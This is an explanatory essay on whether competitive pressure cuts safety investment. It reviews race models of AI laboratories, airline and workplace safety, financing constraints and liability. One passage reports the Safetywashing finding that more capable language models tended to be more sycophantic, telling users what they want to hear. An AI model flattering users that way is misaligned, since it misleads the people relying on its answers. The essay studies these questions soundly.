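# Whether Safety Investment Falls When Competitive Pressure Rises

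## What counts as safety investment and as competitive pressure

The claim is that organisations working with dangerous technology spend less on safety when a rival or a loss threatens them than when they feel secure. If so, safety would be weakest when the stakes of competition are highest. For example, an airline would skimp on maintenance in the year it comes closest to bankruptcy, and an AI laboratory would shorten its tests just as its models become powerful enough to do serious harm.

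*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that competitive pressures "systematically undermine safety investments" wherever speed gives a decisive advantage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more guarded, arguing that liability, coordination and the benefits of a reliable product can all change the outcome. Testing either claim requires first deciding what counts as safety investment and what counts as competitive pressure, because each term covers several things, some of which can rise while others fall.

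### Four measures of safety investment

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power or time that an organisation spends to make an accident or other harm less likely or less severe. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, lists three ways to lower a risk (reducing its severity, its likelihood or people's exposure to it) and advises operators to weigh them against their time, cost and difficulty. Its *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* lists technology, training, processes and procedures as the usual forms of safety investment in aviation.

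In AI the scarce resource is often computing power. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a laboratory's chips among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research, so a chip used for one is unavailable for the others. The opportunity cost of safety is the output, sales or progress that an organisation gives up in this way, and it can far exceed the safety budget. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "alignment tax", the AI field's term for the computing power and time that safety work takes from development. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a rulebook for general-purpose AI, similarly accept that work on large-scale risks merits "significant investment of time and resources". According to ASIS International, an association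 of security professionals, the code also requires them to give their risk managers staff, money, information and computing power.

Much spending serves both safety and another purpose, so researchers need a rule for what counts as safety investment. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has such a rule for environmental spending. Its *Environmental protection expenditure accounts handbook* counts an outlay if the "main purpose" is to prevent, reduce or eliminate environmental damage. Applied to safety, the same rule would include a reactor's containment building but exclude a jet engine that an airline bought to save fuel, even if the new engine also fails less often. The rule is workable, but a company that wants to look careful can redescribe the purpose of its spending.

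Once we have decided what counts as safety investment, we can measure four things: the money spent, the share of the budget, the time allowed for testing, and results such as accident rates. These measures can lead to very different conclusions, as the example of an invented company shows.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 | Safety appears to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 100 | 400 | |
| Money spent on safety | 10 | 20 | rising |
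| Share of budget | 10% | 5% | falling |
| Testing time per product | 12 weeks | 8 weeks | falling |
| Accidents per million hours of use | 2.0 | 1.5 | rising |

The company has doubled its safety spending but halved safety's share of the total, so its managers can truthfully report a rise and its critics a fall. Real Eurostat figures, reprinted in Emirates7's *EU expenditure on environmental protection amounted to €292 billion in 2021*, show a milder case. Spending on environmental protection rose 54% between 2006 and 2021, while its share of the economy stayed at about 2%.

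The right measure of safety investment depends on how safety is produced. If a plant needs one fire brigade whatever its output, money is the right measure, and a fall in safety's share of the budget is harmless. If danger grows with the size of the operation, the share is more informative. Time can matter more than either. Gan's model assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that a laboratory gives 5% of it to safety. The safety team's computing power then grows eightfold over 18 months, but this does not speed up learning, because learning in the model depends only on the share and the time elapsed. In Gan's worked scenario, raising every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. Keeping the share at 5% but stretching the dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69 lowers it to 4.1%. These figures rest on illustrative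 inputs and are not a forecast, but they show that a firm could multiply its safety budget by five and still underinvest in delay, which reduces the risk far more in this scenario.

Outsiders rarely see companies' budgets, so they use proxies for the share spent on safety. Olson (2026) used a rough count of safety staff in the newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*.

People ultimately care about accident rates, but over short periods these are a poor guide to a firm's conduct. Serious accidents are rare, so a firm that neglects maintenance may run for years without one. The number of accidents also depends on how much a firm operates. An airline that cancels half its flights will probably have fewer crashes even if it spends nothing more on safety. Accident data are most informative when researchers can compare many firms over many years.

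### What the word "competition" hides

Competitive pressure is how much an organisation stands to lose to rivals if it slows down or spends on something other than winning. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on the governance of AI, has suggested defining it as ∂*p*/∂*x*, the rate at which a competitor's probability of winning, *p*, rises with its investment in winning, *x*, while the rival's investment stays fixed. This rate is zero in a lottery whose winner is drawn blindly, because trying harder doesn't improve anyone's chances. It is also close to zero for a competitor so far ahead or behind that effort makes little difference, and it is highest when the two are level.

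The expected loss from shifting effort to safety is the resulting drop in the chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 and a laboratory is considering moving ten engineers from development to testing. If it is level with its rival, the move might cut its chance of winning from 50% to 45%, an expected loss of 50. If it has a long lead over its nearest competitor, the same move might cut the chance from 95% to 94.5%, an expected loss of 5. Doubling the prize would double both losses, so a closer rival and a larger prize are separate sources of pressure.

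*Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that competitors compete less when they discover that they are far apart, but may cut corners to win when they discover that they are close. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reasons similarly. It revised its safety policy in early 2026 so that its promise to delay a dangerous model holds only while it believes it has "a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

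Competitive pressure can rise because a market gains firms or because the firms' products become closer substitutes, and these changes can affect investment differently. In *Innovation and Competitive Pressure*, the economist Vives (2008) studied how much firms invest in cutting their production costs. He found that adding firms to a market tends to lower each firm's investment, because each sells less and so gains less from a lower cost per unit. Investment rises when products become closer substitutes, as long as average demand for each product does not shrink, and when the market grows. Vives was writing about innovation, but he extended the results to spending on product quality, so they may also apply to safety that buyers can judge, such as the brakes of a car. There is less reason to expect them to apply to dangers that buyers never see. A study that measures competition only by counting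 the firms in an industry can miss other changes in competitive pressure that have a different effect on investment.

Thinner profits can reduce safety investment in a different way, through a financing constraint. A firm may want to invest in safety, and may know that the investment would pay for itself, but lack the cash or affordable credit to make it. Firms can face this constraint in a quiet market with no prize for being first, while two companies with rich investors can race fiercely without facing it. We can therefore infer little about how rich firms behave in a race from evidence that poor firms neglect maintenance, or the reverse.

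Thin profits can also reflect the business cycle. Spending is procyclical if it rises in good times and falls in bad ones, and countercyclical if it does the reverse. Which label applies can depend on whether spending is measured in money or as a share of the budget. If a firm in a recession cuts its budget from 100 to 70 and its safety spending from 10 to 8, safety spending falls in money terms, which is procyclical, but rises from 10% to 11.4% of the budget, which is countercyclical.

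### Threats from rivals and threats from the hazard

All the pressures so far come from the market. Organisations also face threats from the hazard itself, such as an accident, a resulting lawsuit, or a regulator with the power to close the plant. Grouping both kinds together as "threats" would undermine a test of whether competition reduces safety investment, because competition gives managers a reason to take people off safety work, while the risk of an explosion gives them a reason to put people back.

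The *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* describes an aviation operator as working inside a "safety space" with two boundaries. An operator that puts too much into protection becomes unprofitable and may fail, while one that puts too much into production may have an accident. ICAO training slides label these boundaries bankruptcy and catastrophe. A price war brings the bankruptcy boundary closer, and a near miss makes the catastrophe boundary more visible. A crash can do both, because it can show an airline that its maintenance was inadequate and also drive away the passengers whose fares would have paid for better maintenance. It is therefore hard to predict from theory alone whether the airline will spend more or less on safety afterwards.

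*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) separates the two threats in an experiment where pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development. The researchers kept the rules of the contest fixed and varied how much a participant could lose by making a risky choice. Falling behind in the race drove unsafe choices. This is in slight tension with Dafoe's slope, which flattens for a competitor who is hopelessly behind, though a player who can still catch up has good reason to gamble. The experiment was a two-person game with small stakes, so its results may not carry over to companies' decisions.

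The risk of harm gives an organisation a reason to invest in safety only to the extent that the organisation would bear the harm itself. Harm that a decision causes to people other than the decision-maker is an externality. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that lets its users make sexual images of people without their consent. The victims bear the psychological and social harm, and the developer has too little incentive to prevent it. Liability law might make the developer pay for such harm, but according to the report, it remains unclear how well existing law fits general-purpose AI.

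A shared hazard is a danger that one competitor creates and that would harm all of them. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes the AI case, in which a catastrophe would hurt every firm in the race, whichever firm caused it. Unlike with ordinary pollution, the firm that creates the danger is also a victim, which ought to make it more careful. But each firm controls only its own share of the danger. If three identical firms each create a third of the danger and one halves its contribution, that firm pays the whole cost of doing so, while the total danger to it and everyone else falls by only a sixth. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

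Cuts can also spread from one firm to the next. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a company that speeds up by spending less on safety. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals' places, which gives them a reason to cut as well. In a race to the bottom like this, each competitor lowers its standards because the others have done so or may do so. The process could in principle continue until winning is barely worth the risk.

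### Residual safety

Competition often makes products safer. Parents pay more for a sturdy child seat, and car makers advertise their crash tests. Dafoe sets such cases aside because competition will supply any safety that helps a firm win. He is concerned with residual safety, the safety that remains after removing everything that also helps the firm win customers or the race.

The part that Dafoe removes may be large. The *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* points out that some spending on protection also improves production by sparing the operator the cost of accidents. Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, argue that if damaging AI incidents become common, skill in managing risk could give firms and even nations an advantage.

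*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) scored several dozen language models on twelve tests of general ability, combined the results into one capability score, and checked how closely various safety tests tracked it. Capability had a correlation of 82.2% with scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral norms, and 81.2% with scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A company that simply built a better model would have improved on both, and could have advertised the gain as progress in safety. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the correlation was −66.8%, meaning that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be more sycophantic. Capability is only a proxy for what wins customers, and it may understate the problem with sycophancy, since some customers like flattery.

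Dafoe argues that competition can lead to too little safety even when no danger falls on outsiders. Some economists would instead blame externalities alone, because if a firm and its willing customers bore all the danger, any cut in safety would be one they had chosen. In Dafoe's account, a competitor may rationally accept more danger to itself to keep up, and every competitor may do so without anyone's position improving. Whatever raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's, so the contest itself creates external costs, and the competitors together put too much into winning.

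A drawback of residual safety as a concept is that it makes part of the claim true almost by definition. If the residual is whatever does not help a firm win, a firm that cares more about winning has less reason to pay for it. The open questions are how large the residual is and whether fear of accidents, courts and regulators keeps firms paying for it. Safeguards can also leave the residual, because once buyers begin to ask for one, competition gives firms a reason to provide it.

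There are three main views of how competitive pressure affects safety. The first is that racing against rivals lowers it. The second is that safety depends on spare money, so firms invest in it when they can afford to. The third is that competition and danger make firms safer, because customers leave careless firms and accidents ruin them. The views differ on three factual questions: whether safety is worse in lean years or in booms, whether competition reduces safety that customers cannot see, and whether a firm with a secure lead uses that lead to improve safety or for something else.

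## The view that a race drives safety down

A competitor in a race may fear an accident, judge its probability correctly and have enough money for precautions, yet still cut them because it also fears losing. Economists and philosophers have turned this argument into mathematical models, most of them about AI. In all of these models, a race for a large enough prize makes disaster more likely. The models differ in which number of rivals is most dangerous and in whether competitors who would all prefer to stop can do so.

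### Trading precautions for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI is safe, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The other teams never finish their AIs, so their precautions don't affect the risk.

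Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. How much this helps the team win depends on μ, the spread of capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, the extra point rarely changes the winner, but if they range from 0 to 0.1, it almost always does.

The teams also dislike losing to a rival, and the strength of this dislike, called enmity (*e*), is the same for every team. A team receives 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model includes no customers, courts or regulators that punish a careless team during the race.

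In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Every team is then in the same position, so we can look for a single level of safety that no team would want to leave if all the others had chosen it (a Nash equilibrium). At that level each team wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

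1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, whatever the number of teams.
2. Taking the win from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because the winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and in that case the team receives 1 instead of 1 − *e*. The expected gain is ε × *s* × *e*/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

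Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*ne*). If this value is above 1, they choose complete safety.

With μ and enmity (*e*) both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Adding teams raises the risk because cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams compete, but it makes disaster more likely only if that team wins, which happens less often when there are more teams. Halving enmity doubles the safety level, up to the cap, so two teams choose complete safety and five choose 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

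The two-team case also shows that both teams can end up worse off by cutting safety. If both begin with complete safety, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to 59.5% and its expected payoff to about 0.54, while its rival's payoff falls to about 0.41. The rival has the same reason to cut. Once both have cut to 0.5, each still wins half the time, but half of those wins are disasters, so each team's expected payoff is only 0.25. A binding agreement to maintain complete safety would leave both better off, although either team would gain more if it alone could break the agreement.

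Disaster is even more likely if the teams know how capable they and their rivals are. Larger fields are more dangerous, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the risk because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

### Whether more rivals are worse

The effect of extra rivals depends on who can cause the disaster. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, changed this part of the model. Each player chooses how powerful to let its technology become. More power improves its chance of winning, but if any player crosses an unknown threshold, everyone suffers the disaster. The danger to everyone therefore depends on the least careful player, whether or not that player wins.

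A player that is more careful than its rivals gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level of power. How much restraint they can maintain depends only on the player who most wants to win, so one reckless competitor is enough to make cautious ones behave recklessly too.

Two competitors are more dangerous than one in this model, but further competitors reduce the danger. When the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe, the incentive to loosen restrictions is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This fraction is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. In a crowded field, a little extra power is unlikely to decide the winner, but a catastrophe would harm each player as much as it would in a field of two. By contrast, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's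 carelessness does harm only if that team wins, so the expected harm from it shrinks as the field grows.

Polborn's result also holds only if the prize is modest. If players value victory more than they fear catastrophe, his formula implies that three are more reckless than two. Neither model shows how many AI developers would be safest. The assumption of Armstrong and colleagues fits better if the main danger comes from the first system to reach some level of ability, and Polborn's fits better if any of several systems on the market could cause a catastrophe.

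In Polborn's model, all players drop every restriction if the contest is decisive enough, even if they value victory only slightly and fear catastrophe greatly. Decisiveness measures how much an advantage in power affects who wins, ranging from a lottery that ignores power to a contest that the strongest player is almost certain to win. In a highly decisive contest, each player sees that going slightly further than the others would make victory almost certain.

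### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Polborn later worked with two University of Chicago economists on a model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI.

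In this model, more firms make the race more dangerous, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. If one firm employs all 1,000 engineers in an industry, working faster brings AGI forward but takes nothing from a rival. If five firms employ 200 each, every firm can improve its chance of winning at the others' expense by moving engineers from safety to speed. A firm's safety work also protects only the AGI that it builds, and each firm now has a smaller chance of being the one to build it. All five firms therefore move engineers to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

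In this comparison, dividing a fixed pool among more firms gives each firm more rivals and also makes it poorer. The added danger therefore reflects scarcity as well as competitive pressure.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size above which achieving AGI changes from an expected gain to an expected loss, even for the firm that builds it, and yet the firms keep racing. UChicago Harris (2026), the researchers' policy school, quotes Dziuda as saying that firms would continue "because other firms are racing." An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose winning safely is worth 100 to a firm, a catastrophe would be a loss of 300, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. If the firm wins, it expects 60 − 120 = −60. If a rival wins, it expects −120, because it bears the same risk and receives no prize. Winning is better than losing by 60, although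 both are worse than having no race. The danger is the same in both outcomes, so it does not affect the firm's comparison between them.

Executives who warn of catastrophe while building the technology may sincerely believe in the danger and sincerely want the regulation they ask for. A rule that binds everyone changes what rivals will do, which a firm cannot achieve by leaving the race.

The critical size also determines whether richer firms are safer. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When the number of firms is below the critical size, it can also make AGI safer, because developers can do more safety work alongside their work on capability. Above the critical size, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on AI chips could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms and improve it in one with many. UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda favours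 combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. That advice depends heavily on knowing whether an industry is above or below the critical size, and the model does not provide an estimate for today's AI industry.

### Losing time instead of money

The models so far show that a race can reduce safety but give little idea of how much. Gan tries to estimate the size of the effect by modeling three AI laboratories in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable.

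Racing laboratories choose a share of 50% and finish in 18 months. A common rule that set one share for all three to maximise their joint payoff would cut the share to 0.06% and lengthen the time to finish to 69 months. Progress continues under this rule because the stock of computing power keeps growing.

Gan attributes the difference to two forces. First, the laboratories compete for commercial leadership, and arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds. Second, there is a hazard externality, because each of the three laboratories counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

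Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. Under the common rule, a month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers this sum by at least 0.25 percentage points, which compensates for receiving the profits later. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if the sum falls by about 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 compensate for the later profits, 0.5 arise from the hazard externality, and 7.5 compensate for the worse odds of winning.

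Removing one force at a time gives the following results. The length of the period without the externality follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Three laboratories | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest, externality remains | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| No externality, contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
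| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If the contest is removed first, the chance of catastrophe falls by 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate the race from the common rule, so the contest seems to account for 91% of the gap. If the externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39%. Its average share over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives every private benefit of speed, including better odds of winning, three times as much weight relative to that danger.

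The assumed level of danger matters as much as the order of removal. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second. The average is 44%, so the externality becomes the larger factor.

None of these percentages measures the real AI industry. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, then made the contest strong enough to produce that choice. Gan therefore attributes to the contest any speed that impatience and the externality do not explain. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is about 12% or less, those two explain all of it. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, but the respondents were not estimating the danger of a race at full speed.

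The model fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety research at 5%, so competition cannot reduce it. Competition instead shortens the time between new capabilities, so safety researchers have learned less when each one arrives. Gan notes that a laboratory free to choose its safety share would raise it, because the model's payoffs include nothing for serving customers and the laboratory could move that computing power to safety without lowering its payoff. The model therefore supports the view that races reduce safety only if we count testing and research time as safety investment, and it does not support the narrower claim that racing firms shrink their safety budgets.

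Gan's calculations suggest that bigger safety budgets would achieve less than their sponsors hope. If a regulator requires the three laboratories to use 25% of their computing power for safety, they respond by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. When safety research becomes more productive, racing laboratories also speed up, which cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers audits but not speed, to do little to slow the laboratories.

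Restraint by one laboratory helps somewhat. If it adopts the 0.06% share alone, its two rivals slow down from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that competitors slow down in response to a credible commitment, so both models contradict the common argument that a firm's restraint only lets a less careful competitor take the lead. In Gan's model, though, the restrained laboratory becomes less likely to win.

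### Why firms that want to stop may continue

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause that every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask what prevents two firms from stopping when both would like to.

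In this model, each firm develops its technology until it decides to stop for good. Development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk disappears only when both have stopped. A firm that stops alone is in the worst position, because its rival takes some of its profits while the danger continues. Once the technology is dangerous enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does, but neither wants to stop first.

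If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race eventually ends. There is a point beyond which a firm would find further development too risky even if its rival's technology stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, so neither goes further. Competition may still carry the technology beyond the point where a monopolist would have stopped.

This guarantee no longer holds when a firm takes time to notice that its rival has stopped. Until the rival notices, the firm that stopped loses ground and is still exposed to the danger the rival creates. If the delay is long enough, racing forever can be the best response to a rival that also races forever, and disaster is then certain. If firms notice quickly enough, both always stop eventually. They may still go too far, because each prefers to stop second, but the expected excess shrinks roughly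 in proportion to the delay.

How quick detection must be depends on the danger. If we read the rates in Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example as yearly, development carries a 63% chance of disaster per year, and an average detection delay of less than 15 years is enough to rule out an endless race. If the chance is 45% per year and everything else is unchanged, the delay must be under 7 years. These generous limits suggest that two firms facing a danger this large would not need elaborate monitoring, provided each was sure the other would respond sensibly.

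That proviso is hard to meet. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm suspects the other may be a kind that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race to disaster in every equilibrium, even if neither is that kind of firm. With moderate trust, they may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and an endless race between two sensible firms becomes less likely as trust grows.

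Better monitoring can make matters worse when trust is limited. Suppose two firms agree to stop on the same day. Each may be tempted to continue until it can confirm that the other has kept its word. When confirmation takes years, waiting for it means years of danger, so the firm may as well stop on the agreed day. When confirmation comes sooner, waiting is cheap and the agreement fails. Only when it comes sooner still can a firm safely stop first, knowing that a sensible rival will soon notice and follow. In the yearly version of the example, with each firm giving the other about an 8% chance of being sensible, shortening the average delay below about 28 months destroys the joint stop. Coordination becomes possible again at about 7 months. (Trust can be this low only because the danger is so high.)

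Real companies can also slow down and later resume. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. The firms can race ahead of safety knowledge or keep pace with it, and there is no danger as long as capability stays within what that knowledge can handle.

The result depends on the rate of disaster that the firms would face by racing, which the authors summarise in a single number, the effective hazard. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. There are three cases:

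- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint from a level start is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing remains an equilibrium and unconditional racing does not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety knowledge advances at 90% of the firms' top speed instead of 50%, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Restraint then becomes possible at much lower levels of danger, because a firm gives up less progress by keeping pace with safety knowledge.

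According to this model, greater danger makes firms more careful. That is hard to reconcile with the prediction that safety will be weakest when the technology is most dangerous, and other theorists have reached the opposite conclusion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that a higher risk of ruin widens the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rivals deploy a technology despite its negative expected value. The disagreement depends largely on whether restraint by one side leads to restraint by the other. If waiting simply lets a rival deploy first, the shared danger gives no reason to wait, but it gives both sides a reason to slow down if the rival can see the restraint and has reason to match it. Even then, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, so they may race at a level of danger that would be unacceptable to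 everyone else.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder to maintain. AI companies often use models internally before releasing them, and a rival may not learn of a breakthrough until release. If release comes six months after the breakthrough and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that breaks its promise can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed development before anyone notices. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay before release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a role for outside evaluators who work inside the companies and can report on unreleased models. *Racing to Ruin* gives a reason for caution, since faster detection helps only when the firms trust each other enough or when detection is very fast.

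### The size of the prize and the price of safety

In all these models, safety falls largely because being ahead brings a large reward. In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that don't care who wins choose complete safety, however many teams there are. Gan examines intermediate cases by varying how sensitive the contest is to arrival dates. In the baseline contest, a laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. Halving this sensitivity reduces the research share from 50% to 8% and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, while doubling it raises the research share to its limit of 95% and the chance of catastrophe to 81%.

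Whether AI resembles the milder or the fiercer contest depends on how long a lead lasts. Arriving first is worth little if customers can easily switch to a better model a few months later, but it is worth much more if the leader can lock in its customers or use its AI to speed up its own research. The same company could therefore be cautious in one market and reckless in another.

The models' results also depend on safety slowing progress. Armstrong and colleagues subtract one unit of progress from the score for each unit of safety. Their *s* thus corresponds to residual safety, and the argument is strongest for precautions such as waiting several months to study a model that already works.

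How much such waiting achieves is an empirical question, but Gan assumes the answer. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. If laboratories learned nothing from safety research, going slowly would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even the common rule would not slow them down. Gan also assumes that researchers learn at the same rate whether they work with weak models or strong ones. If they learn mostly from the most capable models, a slow laboratory also learns slowly, and a race reduces safety by less than the gap between 18 and 69 months suggests.

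## The view that firms buy safety when they can afford it

One school of thought holds that a firm's safety investment depends on whether it has money to spare, and that rivals matter only as far as they reduce its profits. In most race models, by contrast, a firm cuts precautions it could afford because it fears losing. If safety depends on spare money, safety investment would be procyclical in a monopoly as much as in a crowded market, and a company with no rivals might still let its boilers rust when money is short.

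*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) linked low profits to accidents at smaller airlines and named three kinds of economic model that could explain the link. A struggling firm may be unable to finance safety, may have little left to lose from an accident, or may not expect to survive long enough to benefit from a good reputation.

### When credit costs more than safety earns

Suppose a firm can spend 10 million now on machine guards and avoid 12 million in lost production, lawsuits and compensation one year from now. If it borrows at 8%, it repays 10.8 million and gains 1.2 million. If it borrows at 25%, it repays 12.5 million and loses 0.5 million. The danger to the workers and the managers' concern for them are the same in both cases.

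A bank might charge 25% because the firm already has heavy debts, or because it doubts the firm will spend the money on machine guards rather than last month's bills. Some firms can't borrow at any interest rate and must pay the 10 million from their own cash. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found more injuries at American firms with more debt. It argues that a high level of safety "may be a luxury that a resource-constrained firm cannot afford," and that such firms may turn down even profitable safety projects to conserve cash.

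Spending on safety can be large. Patterson-UTI, an oil and gas drilling company, estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, about 7% of its income. Firms also need money to cover the work that employees miss. While workers sit on a safety committee, the firm must hire more people or pay overtime to keep output steady. A shortage of cash can therefore reduce safety even if the firm doesn't cut its safety budget.

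Cohn and Wardlaw also consider an argument that debt could make workplaces safer. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that debt disciplines managers into running their operations more efficiently, and an efficient factory may have fewer accidents. This is plausible when a poorly maintained machine both halts production and injures people, but less so for precautions that only prevent accidents.

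### When the firm has little left to lose

Suppose a firm has 50 million in assets and its plant has a 1% chance of an accident that would do 1 billion of damage. The total expected harm is 10 million, but the owners can lose no more than the firm's assets, so their expected loss is only 0.5 million. A better valve that halved the chance of the accident would be worth 5 million to everyone together but 0.25 million to the owners. If it cost 1 million, the owners would buy it only if the firm had more than 200 million in assets. If a few bad years reduced the firm's assets to 10 million, the valve would be worth just 0.05 million to them.

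Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modeled this reasoning. A firm is judgment proof if it can't pay what a court orders it to pay. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, *y* the firm's assets and *L* the harm. A risk-neutral firm spends on care until the last unit of spending reduces its expected loss by one unit, which happens when −*p*′(*x*) × *y* = 1. The efficient level of care satisfies the same equation with *L* in place of *y*. In the example, the firm would spend a further million only if that cut the chance of an accident by at least 2 percentage points, though a cut of 0.1 points would make the expense worthwhile for society. The chance is only 1% to begin with, so the firm spends nothing on any such measure. Shavell's general result is that firms with very few assets take no care, and that above some threshold care rises with assets.

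These results assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing, which gives it a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose the valve costs 0.4 million and a court would accept it as proper care. Under strict liability, the firm with 50 million in assets would not buy the valve, because it saves the owners only 0.25 million. Under the negligence rule, the valve removes their entire expected loss of 0.5 million, so they buy it.

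Insurance could also close the gap, but a poor firm has little reason to want it. Shavell gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go toward damage that this person would never have to pay for. Texas dealt with the problem in 2001 by requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower found that small drillers then broke water protection rules noticeably less often, while large drillers' record did not change. Shavell's model predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that each small driller became more careful, because many cut production and those with the worst environmental records left the market.

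Compulsory insurance works best for precautions that an insurer can check. An insurer can see whether a plant has installed a valve more easily than whether the operators know what to do when the valve fails. If the insurer can't observe the operators' training, insurance may even weaken the firm's reason to train them.

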